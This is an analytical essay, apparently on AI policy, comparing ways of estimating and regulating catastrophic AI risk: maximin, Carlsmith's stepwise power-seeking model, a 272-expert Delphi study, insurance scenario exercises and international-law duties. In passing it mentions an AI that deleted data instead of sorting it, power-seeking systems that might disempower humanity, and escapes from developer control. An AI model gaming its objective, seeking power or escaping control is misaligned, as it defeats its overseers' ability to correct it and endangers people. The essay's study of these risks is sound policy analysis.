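Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, answered in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have never waited for precise probabilities. They act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where important risks are also partly guesswork. Tokson objected especially to the principle that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", because it would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. For a technology with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommended maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

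The historical point is right, but it isn't enough to support Tokson's argument. In Europe's antibiotics case, regulators at least had studies of how the harm could happen. Tokson admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in the other fields. "Nontrivial" is also used here in place of a probability, as it is in the US policy on virus research.

Tokson supports the claim that the risk is nontrivial by citing a survey in which a majority of AI experts reportedly put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher. This is probably the large AI Impacts survey of 2023, whose summary put that share of experts between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss that survey, partly because the researchers who chose to answer may have been more worried than those who didn't.

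Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis in evidence, because each part of an extinction scenario has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which bears on whether it will surpass them generally. One system trained to sort data learned to delete it instead, which bears on whether capable systems will do what people want. And humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Tokson would estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

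### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already done this in 2021, for the risk that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that suitably capable systems would be feasible by then, and an 80 percent chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. There was a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, a 65 percent chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in damaging ways, a 40 percent chance that this would end in the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and a 95 percent chance that such an outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the result is

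0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 percent.

The steps are useful because a critic can say which one is wrong, but they don't make the answer much more stable. Doubling the two 40 percent figures, which would not be absurd, raises the result to about 20 percent. When other researchers reviewed the argument and supplied their own figures, their totals ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent.

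The method works better on harms that have already happened many times. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts, and AI models simulating experts, linked these quantities to scores on hacking tests. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

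These models include the number of attackers, which the AI companies' own safety tests leave out. Security firms can also compare the models' results with real attacks. Modellers would have no real cases to compare with their estimates for an AI-assisted pandemic, and the range of those estimates would depend mainly on whom they asked.

### Howell's different conclusion

Bronwyn Howell agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the necessary knowledge is missing, but argues that risk management itself is the wrong tool. Howell makes this case in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Risk management developed around engineered systems whose behaviour people could specify, while generative AI keeps being adapted and operates among people who are as unpredictable as the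 technology. Rules based on risk management can't prevent a harm that nobody could have known about. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable, and that governments should write rules for particular uses and make sure that victims get redress, perhaps through insurance.

Relying on compensation after harm occurs seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it's a poor answer to a catastrophe, because it requires surviving victims and somebody able to pay them. It also neglects dangers that people can describe but not quantify. Nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, but people can foresee one, and blocking dangerous requests might prevent it.

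Insurers have also become less willing to cover AI. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that a body that drafts standard insurance policies has released a template excluding damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Neither buyers nor sellers know how to price cover for such damage.

### Where Kapoor and Narayanan stand now

Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in a preface that the current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. Their objection is only to estimates of existential risk. Narayanan is an adviser to a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys about AI, and he considers that work extremely valuable.

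In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a follow-up essay, they concede that governments drastically underinvest in protection against other catastrophes. Their main example is a 2019 report, published before Covid, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They also think cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for an extended period. But they still regard warnings of extinction as sincere but wrong, and as a distraction from better-supported dangers.

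By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling advanced AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. Their top priority is resilience, which they call the most neglected defence and which means the capacity of hospitals, networks and institutions to withstand harm from any source. Making AI systems themselves safe is only one part of their plan.

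Resilience fits the 2024 advice well, because vaccine factories and backup systems are worth having whatever the probability of an AI disaster. But a policy that is worthwhile even when the risk is negligible will usually be fairly cheap. The advice excludes expensive precautions that would look foolish if the risk were small, though these may be the most valuable ones if it is large.

### What 272 experts meant by 10 percent

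The largest recent attempt to supply numbers is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

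They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These are the average chances they gave to catastrophe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
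| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With them, five still did, and none fell below 5 percent.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a far lower figure, putting the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. Earlier forecasting tournaments had required about 800 million deaths. An expert could therefore, without contradiction, give 20 percent in the Delphi study while thinking mainly of cybercrime and a tiny figure in a tournament.

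The averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 91 percent, the average is 10 percent, a figure that none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no history, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief and the 10 percent line as a convenient reference level, and small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it.

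Combining the risks would also be a mistake, because they overlap and the experts never estimated the combined chance. One AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under several headings. Eighteen independent dangers at 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but if the dangers overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

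Like Gryphon's work on viruses, the study is more useful for comparing risks than for measuring them. Experts who disagree about the level of risk can still agree that weapons deserve more attention than, say, biased hiring software. But comparing the two scenarios gives only weak evidence for any particular safeguard, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have pictured different policies.

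### Limits from other industries

Saeri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the study's directors, summarised the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

Under one such threshold, Britain's safety regulator considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly 100 times higher. Some of the Delphi study's catastrophes could also be far deadlier, but others would kill nobody, and the British limit applies to one site while the experts were judging the entire world. A hundred sites that each just met the limit would together have such an accident about once in 50 years.

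Some researchers want AI companies to set their own numerical limits, such as on how far a model may raise the chance of a major cyberattack. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung favour setting such limits but not relying on them directly. A company would use the limit to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then test for those capabilities, because it can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

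This is a sensible compromise, and it would help with the complaint that outsiders can't tell why a company set its threshold where it did. A nuclear engineer can check a limit on reactor accidents against decades of records of pump and valve failures, but an AI company with the same limit would have to guess most of the calculation while having a commercial interest in the result.

### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

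The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a terrorist attack without asking how likely the attack is. In its 2024 request for data, the federal terrorism insurance programme described a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. An insurer can work this out from its list of policies in the area, even if it has no idea how likely such an attack is.

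*Dark Speculation*, the 2025 paper by Carpenter and colleagues that contrasted AI with drug safety, proposes something similar for AI, with probabilities added. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

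Their mathematical model adds up the losses from events that occur at random over some period. Suppose the historical record shows one $1 billion AI accident every five years, an average of $200 million a year. The writers then describe an attack on the power grid of a kind that has never happened. If the underwriters estimate that the attack has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause $150 billion in losses, it adds $300 million a year to the expected loss. An estimate based on the record alone would leave out more than half of the total.

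The model sorts events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round of storytelling moves a few events from the third group to the second. The model is therefore one of the few proposals for addressing ignorance as well as deep uncertainty, although nobody can tell how many events remain in the third group.

Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to be independent of each other. This seems wise, since someone who has just invented a vivid disaster is likely to overestimate its probability. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, because a bomb on a particular Atlanta corner on a Tuesday is less likely than a bomb somewhere in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

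The original dispute remains. A second underwriter might put the grid attack at 1 in 5,000, which cuts its expected cost to $30 million a year, and no one can tell from the record who is right. The $150 billion loss is easier to argue about, because engineers know which cities would lose power and economists can estimate what a day without it costs. An agency could use that loss in a break-even analysis without accepting either underwriter's odds.

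In August 2026, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) called on the federal government to run the terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. One obstacle is that insurers can consult their policies to estimate terrorism losses but may have no policies that cover AI. US law requires them to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies could truthfully answer that a terrible AI disaster would cost them nothing. The exercise would then have to ask about losses to everyone, which are harder to estimate and which insurers have less reason to estimate carefully.

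### A duty under international law

Some lawyers think this debate starts in the wrong place because states already have a duty to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without scientific certainty.

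International law offers some support for this. The United Nations committee that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights wrote in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In 2011 an international tribunal, advising on deep seabed mining, found that states must take precautions where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". That test does not require an estimate of probability, and the misbehaviour of existing AI systems might well meet it.

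The argument's main weakness is that states have never agreed that precaution binds them in general. The seabed opinion concerned one activity under one treaty, and the committee's interpretations aren't binding. China has signed but not ratified the rights treaty, and the United States denies that it owes duties under it to people abroad, who would make up most of the victims of a global catastrophe. Even a state that accepted the duty would have to take only reasonable measures, and could claim that requiring companies to publish safety frameworks was enough. The argument therefore supports a duty not to ignore the danger more strongly than it supports any particular measure.

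### If nobody ever finds the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that reliable estimates of extinction risk could become available one day, though they don't expect them. If none ever does, then under their rule about the burden of evidence, no estimate could justify restricting AI development, however large the danger. To avoid that result, they would have to say what evidence other than a probability would be enough, such as repeated escapes from a developer's control. Their case for resilience wouldn't change. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also makes reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy, and most of its case for research would still hold because researchers could still learn which defences work.

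For Tokson's argument, permanent ignorance removes the best reason to wait, which is the hope of knowing more later. But maximin would then recommend the same restrictions in fifty years as today, however many medicines and however much growth were lost, unless someone showed that the worst case was impossible. Tokson would also need a better reason than a survey for calling the risk nontrivial, because asking more people doesn't make a guess more reliable if nobody can ever check it.

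Howell already assumes that the knowledge will never come, so the argument doesn't change, and it still has no answer to disasters too large to compensate for. The legal argument is also unaffected, because plausible indications of harm are enough to trigger the duty.

Numerical limits are affected most, because a company could never show that it had met a limit on the chance of catastrophe unless it could control a step that every route to disaster must pass through. Engineers hope to do this with the container for rocks brought back from Mars. For some AI dangers, theft of a model's weights may be such a step, and a company can at least test its security against theft. But a company has no comparable way to contain a model that hundreds of millions of people can already use.
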